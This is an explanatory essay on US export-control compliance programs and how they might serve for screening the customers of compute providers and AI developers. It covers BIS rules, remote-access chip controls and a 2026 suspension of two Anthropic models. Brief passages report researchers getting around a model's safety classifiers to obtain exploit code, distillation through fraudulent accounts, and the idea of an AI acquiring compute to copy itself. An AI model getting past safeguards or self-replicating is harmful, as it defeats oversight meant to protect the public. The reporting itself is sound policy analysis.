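# Export-Control Compliance Programs as a Model for Screening the Customers of AI Companies

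## What an export compliance program contains and why companies keep one

An internal compliance program (ICP) consists of the written procedures, staff and checks a company uses to comply with export-control law. Makers of lasers, sensors, chips and encryption software keep such programs because governments restrict who may buy these products and for what purpose, so the company has to decide whether each sale can go ahead. In the United States, the usual template comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS calls an ICP an "export compliance program".

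Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models now face a similar task. In November 2026, for instance, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third-country data centers, where the customer uses the hardware without receiving it. Export control is an obvious place to look for an existing procedure, since exporters have screened their customers for decades.

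### When a sale needs a license

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical know-how. Most exports need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on five facts listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

Whether a license is needed depends partly on the combination of item and destination, so the same sensor may go freely to one country and need a license for another. The end user (who finally uses the item) or the end use (what it is used for) can each make a license necessary, even for an ordinary item that is not on any control list. A company that sells only harmless products therefore still has to know its customers. BIS can also notify an individual company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a license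 for a named item or transaction.

Much of the work aims to prevent diversion, in which an item goes from its approved buyer to a forbidden user, use or destination. A forbidden buyer has good reason not to order in its own name. BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*, the 2017 template for an ICP, singles out transshipment hubs, trading centers that handle so much cargo that diversion is easy.

Civil liability under the EAR is strict. The basic prohibition in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* covers any transaction contrary to the regulations, regardless of what the seller knew, so an exporter who misreads a table in good faith still violates them. Criminal punishment requires willfulness and can reach a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

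Some of the prohibitions depend on knowledge, which the EAR define broadly. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer such awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A post on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog dates this standard to 1996 and summarizes it as the question "What did you really think was happening?"

A red flag is a fact about a transaction that suggests a forbidden user, use or destination. BIS lists red flags in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which takes its name from the banking practice (KYC for short) of establishing who a customer is, who owns it and whether its stated purpose is credible. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for a very expensive machine that companies normally finance, and a freight forwarder, whose business is moving other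 people's goods, being listed as the final destination. A company that learns of a red flag must inquire, and if the answers do not explain it, the company should drop the sale or put the matter to BIS. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. Telling the sales force not to ask about end use is "self-blinding", which BIS usually treats as making a violation worse.

Under the "Know Your Customer" duty, BIS accepts that an exporter may rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless there is a red flag or an express requirement. The legal minimum is therefore mostly reactive. A good ICP goes well beyond that minimum and checks every new customer, because a company that never checks its buyers will learn about a bad one only from an investigator.

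### The eight elements

BIS's template has eight elements: management commitment, risk assessment, export authorization, recordkeeping, training, audits, handling violations, and building and maintaining the manual. Earlier lists were longer, but their substance was much the same. BIS's *Top 10 Key Elements of an Effective Export Management and Compliance Program*, which a web archive captured in 2008, listed competent personnel as a separate element. BIS's *Compliance Guidelines* (2011) had nine elements, with the handling of violations and corrective action as separate items. The 2017 edition merged those two.

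BIS puts management commitment first and calls it the most important factor. In practice, the chief executive signs a statement, reissued every year, that the company will make no sale contrary to the regulations. Employees sign to confirm that they have read it, and contractors should accept it as a condition of doing business. The budget and the reporting line have more force than these signatures, which are easy to give. BIS wants compliance staff to have real authority, and it names "sales in charge of compliance" as an example of a conflict of interest.

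In the risk assessment, the company looks for weak points in its products, organization and customers. It may find, for example, that its engineers email drawings abroad without asking anyone, or that it sells through distributors and cannot name the end users. BIS's *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)* advises repeating the assessment at least once a year. The findings should shape the authorization procedure, which the company uses every day.

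The supporting elements are more routine. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years, and BIS suggests keeping some that are not legally required, such as a note of which engineer classified a product and why. All employees get basic training, and those who ship goods, hire people or handle controlled technology get more. The company should conduct a full internal audit at least once a year and occasionally hire an outside auditor if it can afford one. It also needs a channel for reporting suspected violations (preferably with an anonymous option), a procedure for investigating them, and a rule on when to tell the government.

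All this goes into a manual, which may run from a dozen to more than a hundred pages and will probably take several months to write. BIS advises newcomers to start with this last element because it covers assembling the team. The agency will also review a US organization's draft for free, but only once.

### The four authorization steps

BIS calls export authorization "the meat" of an ICP for any company with products on the control list. Authorization has four steps, and their order matters because each one narrows the next.

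The exporter first determines jurisdiction, meaning which agency controls the item. The State Department generally controls weapons and other defense articles under a different set of rules. Some things fall outside the EAR, including most publicly available technology and software.

The exporter next classifies its products. The Commerce Control List assigns each listed item an export control classification number based on its technical specifications. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS, which must answer. Using the wrong number does not excuse exporting without a license that the correct number would have required. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list go into a residual class, EAR99.

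Whether an export needs a license depends on both the item and its destination. Each classification number carries one or more reasons for control. Number 6A007, which covers gravity meters, has three: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. If there is an X in any of the matching cells, the export needs a license unless a published license exception fits. Companies usually work this out in advance and keep a table of products and countries, so that a clerk can look up the answer. Exporters don't use the chart for EAR99 items, because for most destinations the nature of these items doesn't by itself make a license necessary.

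In the last step, screening, the company checks every party to the deal (buyer, end user, intermediate recipients, freight forwarder) against the government's lists of restricted parties. These include the Denied Persons List, which covers people who have lost their export privileges, and the Entity List, which covers foreign parties to whom exports need a special license. BIS recommends screening when the order arrives and again before shipment. The matching software produces false positives, so someone has to decide whether a flagged party is the one on the list or only has a similar name, and record why.

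List searches are the easiest part of the procedure to automate, but they catch only those listed parties who use their real names. The rest of the procedure depends on people noticing something odd and being able to act on it. BIS therefore wants a hold-and-release process in which any employee can stop a questionable order but only designated people can release it.

### One order, start to finish

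In a hypothetical case, a US manufacturer receives a $2 million order for servers with advanced AI chips. The buyer is new and is in a country for which the manufacturer's table shows no license requirement. The manufacturer already has the servers' jurisdiction and classification on file from earlier sales, so the order goes to screening.

A compliance clerk looks up the buyer's address and finds a small rented office, which proves nothing, since companies often keep their servers elsewhere. The buyer's website describes hotel-booking software, and its email address matches the site. The company register lists a holding company as the owner. The buyer signs an end-use statement saying that it will use the servers in its own facility to forecast demand for hotel rooms. The clerk checks the buyer, the holding company, the directors and the freight forwarder against restricted-party lists and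 finds one near match, a director with a common name. The clerk records that his address and date of birth differ from those of the listed man.

The shipping papers then arrive, listing the freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination. The buyer has also declined installation, which the manufacturer normally provides. Both are on BIS's list of red flags. A shipping employee places a hold on the order, which prevents the order system from printing a label.

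The export compliance manager, who reports to the legal department and earns no commission, decides whether to release the order. She asks where the servers will run, who will install them and who owns the holding company. The buyer sends a genuine data-center lease and the name of a local installer, which resolves the flags. It also sends an ownership chart showing that its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, so the order now needs a license. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that advanced computing items need a license if the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the recipient itself is. The manager cannot release the order without a license, but she can apply for one or refuse the order.

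The list search found nothing. The manager learned the decisive fact by asking about ownership, and asked because a shipping employee had noticed a warehouse address.

The rules on ownership are also the least settled. If the Shenzhen parent had been on the Entity List, BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would also have mattered. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own at least half, and it requires an exporter who knows of a listed owner to determine the percentage. BIS suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China. Compliance departments may have to rewrite their ownership checks on a few weeks'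 notice for reasons unrelated to how risky the buyers are.

### Technology that never leaves the building

A company can export without shipping anything, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, is not a deemed export. A demonstration, a site visit or a conversation can be a release. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, and the licensing requirement does not cover fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish.

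Companies manage this risk with a Technology Control Plan, which keeps controlled technology away from staff and visitors who are not authorized to see it. BIS lists six components: physical security, information security, personnel screening, corporate commitment, training, and self-evaluation. Suppose a sensor maker hires an engineer on a work visa. Before she opens any drawings, the company uses their classification and her country to check whether a license is required, as it would for a shipment. If one is, the company keeps her out of the relevant laboratory and folders until the license arrives. For foreign visitors, BIS suggests a log of each person's name, nationality and employer, the date and purpose of the visit, the people visited, and a summary of what happened.

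The method depends on the company knowing which of its files are controlled and who can open them. BIS therefore recommends that companies catalog both their technology and the foreign nationals on their staff, and route all hiring through one office so that nobody starts work unscreened.

### Why companies bother

The Export Administration Regulations do not generally require an internal compliance program. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges this in a list of excuses that compliance managers can expect from their bosses, and suggests replying that a program makes operations more orderly and reliable. That is true but would not persuade many chief executives, and the penalties for export violations are a better argument.

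BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR) sets a base penalty based on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. The statutory maximum per violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024), whichever is greater. If the server manufacturer had shipped its $2 million order without a license and BIS had charged a single violation, the base penalties would be as follows.

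| | Company disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | up to $1 million | up to $2 million |
| Egregious case | up to $2 million | up to $4 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure up or down. It can also deny a company its export privileges, which could be far worse than the fine for a firm that depends on foreign sales. Self-disclosure halves the ceiling, but only if BIS receives the report before the government learns of the matter from another source and opens an inquiry. A company that has no way to find its own violations will rarely report them in time.

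Companies are now less certain to get credit for the program itself. Under both the 2011 and the 2017 guidelines, an effective ICP would count as a mitigating factor of "great weight". BIS still offers the 2017 document as its template, but in September 2024 it revised its penalty guidance to make the program a "general factor" that can lower or raise the penalty. BIS considers whether the program was adequate when the violation happened, whether it uncovered the problem, and what the company did next. A program that nobody follows should earn little credit. A company that deliberately doesn't disclose a significant violation its program uncovered faces a heavier penalty.

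To some extent, this rewards companies for not looking, because a firm that never audits its sales has nothing to conceal. The broad definition of knowledge limits the advantage, since ignoring an obvious red flag can count as knowing, but it does less about violations that left no obvious trace. Diligence does not give a company immunity either. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbor tied to its red-flag guidance and would have deleted the guidance's statement that it "does not change or interpret the EAR", but the guidance still contains that statement.

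An ICP is sometimes mandatory. BIS can require employee training and outside audits as part of a settlement, so a company that had no program may end up with one on the government's terms. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 requires an ICP of any exporter using a global license, a single authorization that can cover many shipments to several buyers or countries, unless the national authority considers one unnecessary. The United States had a similar requirement for its Special Comprehensive Licenses. Under both kinds of license, the government no longer reviews each shipment, so it wants evidence that someone competent is doing so.

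Licensing for AI chips has moved toward such conditions. In January 2026, the administration replaced a presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review for exporters who meet conditions including security and testing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

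## Screening customers who rent computing power

The hotel-software company that ordered servers from a US manufacturer needed a license because its ultimate parent was in Shenzhen. It would not have needed one to rent the same servers by the hour from a data center in Malaysia. BIS treated rented computing power as a service, while the EAR cover goods, software and technology.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In that opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. By similar reasoning, a company did not export anything by letting foreigners use commercial software on its US server, provided they could not download the software and received no code, license key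 or controlled technology.

This view became much more important in October 2022, when BIS imposed controls on advanced AI chips, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. A Chinese laboratory could no longer buy the chips unless its supplier had a license, but it could still rent them abroad. Renting served the laboratory almost as well, because it needed only the results of the chips' calculations, which it could get over the internet.

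### Egan and Heim's proposal

Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI infrastructure, and Egan and Heim (2023) later worked out what these would involve in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Compute providers are companies that rent out computing power, usually cloud companies. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require them to identify their heaviest users, keep records on them and report the risky ones.

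The scheme would apply only above a threshold, so most customers would never notice it. The threshold would be a total number of operations, because providers can calculate that from the chip-hours they bill. For example, a customer that runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, that is roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations, though real workloads reach only a fraction of the peak. The government would consult industry and revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

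Above the threshold, the provider would verify who the customer was, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile specified by the government, and the government could also require it to deny them access. Egan and Heim also suggest amending the EAR to place restrictions on above-threshold rentals by companies on the Entity List. In a footnote, they add that providers should make sure each customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tries to acquire computing power to copy itself.

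They preferred screening customers who rent computing power to relying on chip controls alone because a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. A few chips in China would not worry them, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster, and the US government would not know what the cluster was doing. A provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut off access at any time. Regulators could therefore leave small users alone and stop large ones, which an export license cannot do after delivery.

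Egan and Heim also had commercial reasons. They opposed a July 2023 bill that would have banned remote access from China and Macau to controlled chips, arguing that US cloud companies would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. Oversight of rentals would also let the government see who was training the largest models, which could help it enforce later safety rules at home.

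A provider can measure precisely how much computing power a customer uses, but a count of chip-hours doesn't show what the customer is training, and end use is one of the two main things an exporter has to ask about. Suspending an account also doesn't undo earlier use, so a customer that has already trained a model and downloaded it loses very little.

### From proposal to regulation

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run customer identification programs. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise substantial control over it. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber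 activity, and the department could have restricted particular accounts.

The identity checks had no computing threshold, so they would have applied to a foreign student renting one small server as well as a laboratory renting thousands of chips. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the new administration revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. BIS's 2026 chip rules do not adopt the proposal.

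BIS turned to guidance in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It gave chip sellers a list of red flags, such as a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it is ordering. A companion statement warned that a sale may require a license if the seller knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train models for a customer headquartered in China, and the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such guidance creates no new license requirement, but it makes it harder for a seller to claim later that it noticed nothing suspicious.

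KYC became a formal condition of some chip sales on January 15, 2026, when a new rule introduced case-by-case review for some advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026). The rule covers exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to users in China and Macau. Applicants must certify that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. They must also list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is located in, China, Russia, Iran or five other named places. The receiving facility must limit the computing power it rents out, for both training and running models.

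The rule's other conditions include a test of each shipment by an independent US laboratory and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. The laboratory can measure the chips, but the KYC promise is harder to check because a data center in China does the screening, and its customers are the people BIS is worried about.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now governs remote access. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. It took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, but BIS may still change it after the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

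Under the rule, the license requirement still applies to the chip. BIS did not redefine renting as exporting, and Wiley describes the old position as narrowed but not entirely overturned. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, reexport it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data center that will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

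A chip seller therefore has to ask about its customer's customers. The compliance manager at the server manufacturer wanted to know who owned the buyer, and she would also have to ask who would rent computing power from it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. TPP is roughly the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A customer would therefore exceed the threshold with 758 H100s, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

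This threshold differs from the one Egan and Heim wanted because TPP measures speed and ignores time. On its face, the rule covers a customer who rents 800 H100s for a week but not one who rents 700 for a year, although the year-long rental provides about 45 times as much computing. A threshold based on speed is easier to apply before a shipment, when nobody has used the chips yet. The rule is also more lenient than the one for purchases, since a Chinese-owned company needs a license to receive even a small number of advanced chips. Egan and Heim's argument about pooling supports treating rentals more leniently, because a tenant can't take the chips away.

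It is less clear whose use counts toward the total. In its preamble, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. A data center with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would be over the limit if their use is added together, but far below it if each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster identifies how use is added up as a key issue for comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

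According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid it simply by spreading one customer over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites whose networks let them pool their hardware, divide up the work and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. Two such sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

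The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in the Gulf buys 2,000 H100s for local banks, and a year later the banks leave and a company with a parent in Beijing takes 1,000 of the chips. The chips haven't moved, but under the EAR a change of end use or end user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, and this one needs a license. The data center's owner or operator has to obtain the license, even if it took no part in the original export. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring KYC from compute providers, because a provider has to know who owns its tenants to tell when it needs a license.

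Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before publication have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will review applications under the new control case by case. Data centers that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may dispute whether they ever needed permission.

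The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose what visitors see. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business, but it makes the customer's purpose matter again. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so a provider relying on the exemption needs some evidence of what its tenant is running. Egan and Heim could say that their scheme required no privacy trade-off because it used billing data, but billing data won't show whether a tenant is running a recommender system.

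BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The government will review sales to most other buyers in these countries before any data center opens.

### Finding out who owns the customer

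A test based on the ultimate parent's headquarters requires a company to trace its customers' ownership. A customer can have a Singapore name, office and bank account while the parent three levels up is in Shanghai. BIS therefore requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls those customers, even through other companies.

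The suspended Affiliates Rule would make sellers check minority owners as well, because it adds together the stakes of all listed companies. If one company on the Entity List owned 30 percent of a data center operator and another owned 25 percent, their combined 55 percent would exceed the rule's 50 percent threshold, and a seller would have to treat the operator as listed too.

The first suspension ran until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). When BIS extended the suspension into January, it said it would consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. China's Commerce Ministry also extended the suspension of its own measures, by two months from November 10, citing the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

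The headquarters test in the November rule does not depend on any of this and can give a different answer. If an unlisted retailer in Shenzhen wholly owns a subsidiary in Singapore, the November rule covers the subsidiary, but the Affiliates Rule would not. The Affiliates Rule would cover the operator with two listed minority shareholders, but the November rule may not, since the operator may have no Chinese parent. A compliance department that records only the ultimate parent will have to question its customers again if the Affiliates Rule comes back in January. It would do better to get the full ownership chart, with percentages, the first time.

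### Objections

The most obvious complaint is cost, because a cloud company may have very many customers and tracing owners takes far longer than searching a list. BIS estimates that its general license application takes 29.7 minutes, which might cover filling in the form but gives little idea of the work involved. Egan and Heim answer that a threshold limits the work to a few large accounts, which can bear the expense. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 chips cost about $13 million a year, so a few days of a compliance officer's time is a small expense. The answer is less convincing if small accounts count toward a common total, because the provider would then have to know which of its small customers have Chinese parent companies.

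Customers who rent through resellers are harder to screen. A reseller rents capacity in bulk and rents it out again, so the data center operator sees one customer where there may be fifty. The November rule covers indirect access, and an operator can require its resellers by contract to identify their tenants. But a reseller has good reason to withhold its customer list from a supplier that could approach those customers directly. The 2024 proposal would have addressed this by making resellers identify their tenants themselves, leaving the operator to rely on checks it did not make.

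Shell companies can defeat an ownership check if the ownership records name a front man. Unlike an exporter, a provider that rents out computing power has a continuing relationship with the customer, in which it can see who pays, where the log-ins come from and how fast usage grows. That helps less when a customer splits its demand. If three shell companies each rented 300 H100s from unconnected providers, they would have 900 in total, but no provider would see more than 300. Egan and Heim anticipated such evasion and called for providers to cooperate, with government guidance on what they may share under antitrust law. Splitting also has a drawback for the customer, because training one model across separate clusters is slow and awkward. Running a finished model for many users is much easier to divide, and Egan and Heim left that kind of use out of their scheme.

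The objection that customers will move to foreign clouds is strong against any duty that falls only on US providers, as the 2024 proposal mostly did. It is weaker against the November rule, because a foreign cloud that wants advanced US chips faces the same license requirement as an American one. The rule may even favor clouds on US soil. It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a chip that a US company buys and installs in Virginia appears to fall outside it, even if a Chinese-owned customer rents the chip.

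A foreign government could still tolerate data centers that ignore the rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. Those threats are effective only while the country wants American chips. Customers who can manage with Chinese chips can rent from a provider that has never bought anything subject to the EAR.

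## Screening the people and companies that use AI models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two AI models the company had released that Tuesday. The requirement covered foreign persons abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer who later sued over the order alleged that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

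### From the order to its withdrawal

Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model. Fable was released to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity.

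Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do everything Fable did in the Amazon report.

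Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a developer has an email address, an internet address and a registration form that does not ask about nationality. Users can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Even a perfect location check would have missed some of the people the order covered, because it also applied to foreign persons inside the United States.

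Checking passports would not have been enough either, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A Brazilian with a green card could have kept using Fable even though her brother, on a student visa, could not. Business accounts are even harder to screen, because the developer's customer is a company and any of its employees may be using the model.

On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which exempted the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This made screening manageable, because Anthropic only had to recognize approved organizations and no longer had to sort employees by nationality.

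The government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic reported no new nationality check. It had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Government researchers had tested the classifier. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* adds that Anthropic promised to search its own systems for weaknesses, tell the government about misuse and consult it before later releases. In effect, the government accepted a better filter on the model's behavior, although the gap in establishing who was using the model remained.

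### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's order assumed that letting someone use a model can amount to exporting it. BIS had advised cloud companies differently for years. BIS (2009) told a provider that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, although it still needed a license if it knew its service would directly assist certain weapons programs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this opinion, a related one from 2011 and BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) were still on the BIS website when the order arrived.

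For users inside the United States, the dispute is over what counts as a "release", because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this can happen when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or code, or through a spoken or written exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees neither the model's source code nor its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which someone would need to run a copy. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

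The essay compares the model with object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is less useful for the user in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. For that user, Anthropic has a better argument under the 2014 opinion, which is that the software stayed on the server and only the results crossed the border.

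The government could respond that access to a model is a slow way of handing it over if a competitor can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But distillation takes a great many questions, so it is a better argument for monitoring bulk use and linked accounts than for cutting off ordinary foreign users. Asking for nationality at sign-up would do little to prevent distillation, because people who open fraudulent accounts will also lie about their nationality.

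*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different theory, in which the controlled items are the model's individual answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and an answer may contain such information. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the developer plainly sends the answer to the user. The 2014 opinion is compatible with this theory, because BIS found no export of software in cloud use but said there "may be export of technology".

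But the theory fits the June order poorly. Lutnick applied the license requirement to the two models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled items the models would help someone make. He also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign person in the world. BIS had often used is-informed letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

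In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless explains the government's side, which is that export controls have long covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear foreigners could unlock a dangerous capability may reasonably stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. An exporter's compliance staff do much the same when they put a doubtful order on hold, but the Fable 5 suspension cut off hundreds of millions of users rather than a single order.

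The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would give BIS clearer authority to apply export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though Rozenshtein found the legal framework behind the order "facially plausible".

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, might have decided the question. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case left the question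 open. BIS's November rule on data centers doesn't settle it either, because that rule applies to chips.

### Developers as exporters of answers

In the Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam, of the Law Reform Institute, argues that AI developers may already be exporters, whatever the law says about access to their models. The EAR and the State Department's rules for weapons both control information according to its content, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The exporter is whoever determines and controls the sending, and Khawam thinks this is the developer when a model runs on the developer's servers. Because civil liability is strict, the developer would not automatically escape it if a user tricked the model.

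In its 2009 opinion, however, BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data its customers produce, even if they send it abroad. But that provider did not see the programs its customers were running. An AI developer built the system that writes the answer, so the comparison with an ordinary cloud company is weak.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models give out export-controlled information. Working with an expert who had done classification work for the State Department, it asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and other defense articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user might obtain more.

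The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they did not measure how often models give such answers, so these results establish less than they may seem to. They also withheld the categories, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the classifications. Much of what a model produces is already public and therefore exempt. Khawam responds that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private reply to one user is not a publication.

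A developer that accepts this argument has three bad options. It can try to classify each answer as the model writes it, but classifying an answer takes an expert hours, and the result depends on who is asking. The same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States and be off limits to a Russian in Russia. It can block whole technical fields, which would make the model far less useful to engineers and students with legitimate work. Or it can release the model without such controls and risk breaking the law.

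An exporter avoids this choice because it classifies a product once, before any customer appears, and then checks a table to see whether a sale needs a license. A model has no fixed list of products to classify in advance. Khawam therefore wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive fields and not to require developers to catch every controlled answer.

Employees are easier to screen because their employer knows who they are, but they may use early versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards. Khawam proposes that AI developers adopt Technology Control Plans, as universities and defense companies already do, and log how their staff use internal models. Even with such a plan, each of Anthropic's foreign researchers would have needed a license on June 12, but the company would have had a way to keep its other researchers working on the models.

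Khawam's staff proposal is explicitly modeled on an export compliance procedure. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* comes close to using that model, advising developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Egan and Heim took the name of their scheme for compute providers from banking. Trusted access, in which a developer opens a model or capability only to customers it has vetted, only resembles an internal compliance program (ICP). Anthropic, for example, presents Glasswing as a cybersecurity program.

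### What developers check

The broadest restrictions are based on a customer's country and owners. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies, wherever they operate, from using its models for any purpose if they are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule has a similar ownership test, but it depends on whether the owner is on the Entity List rather than where the owner is headquartered.

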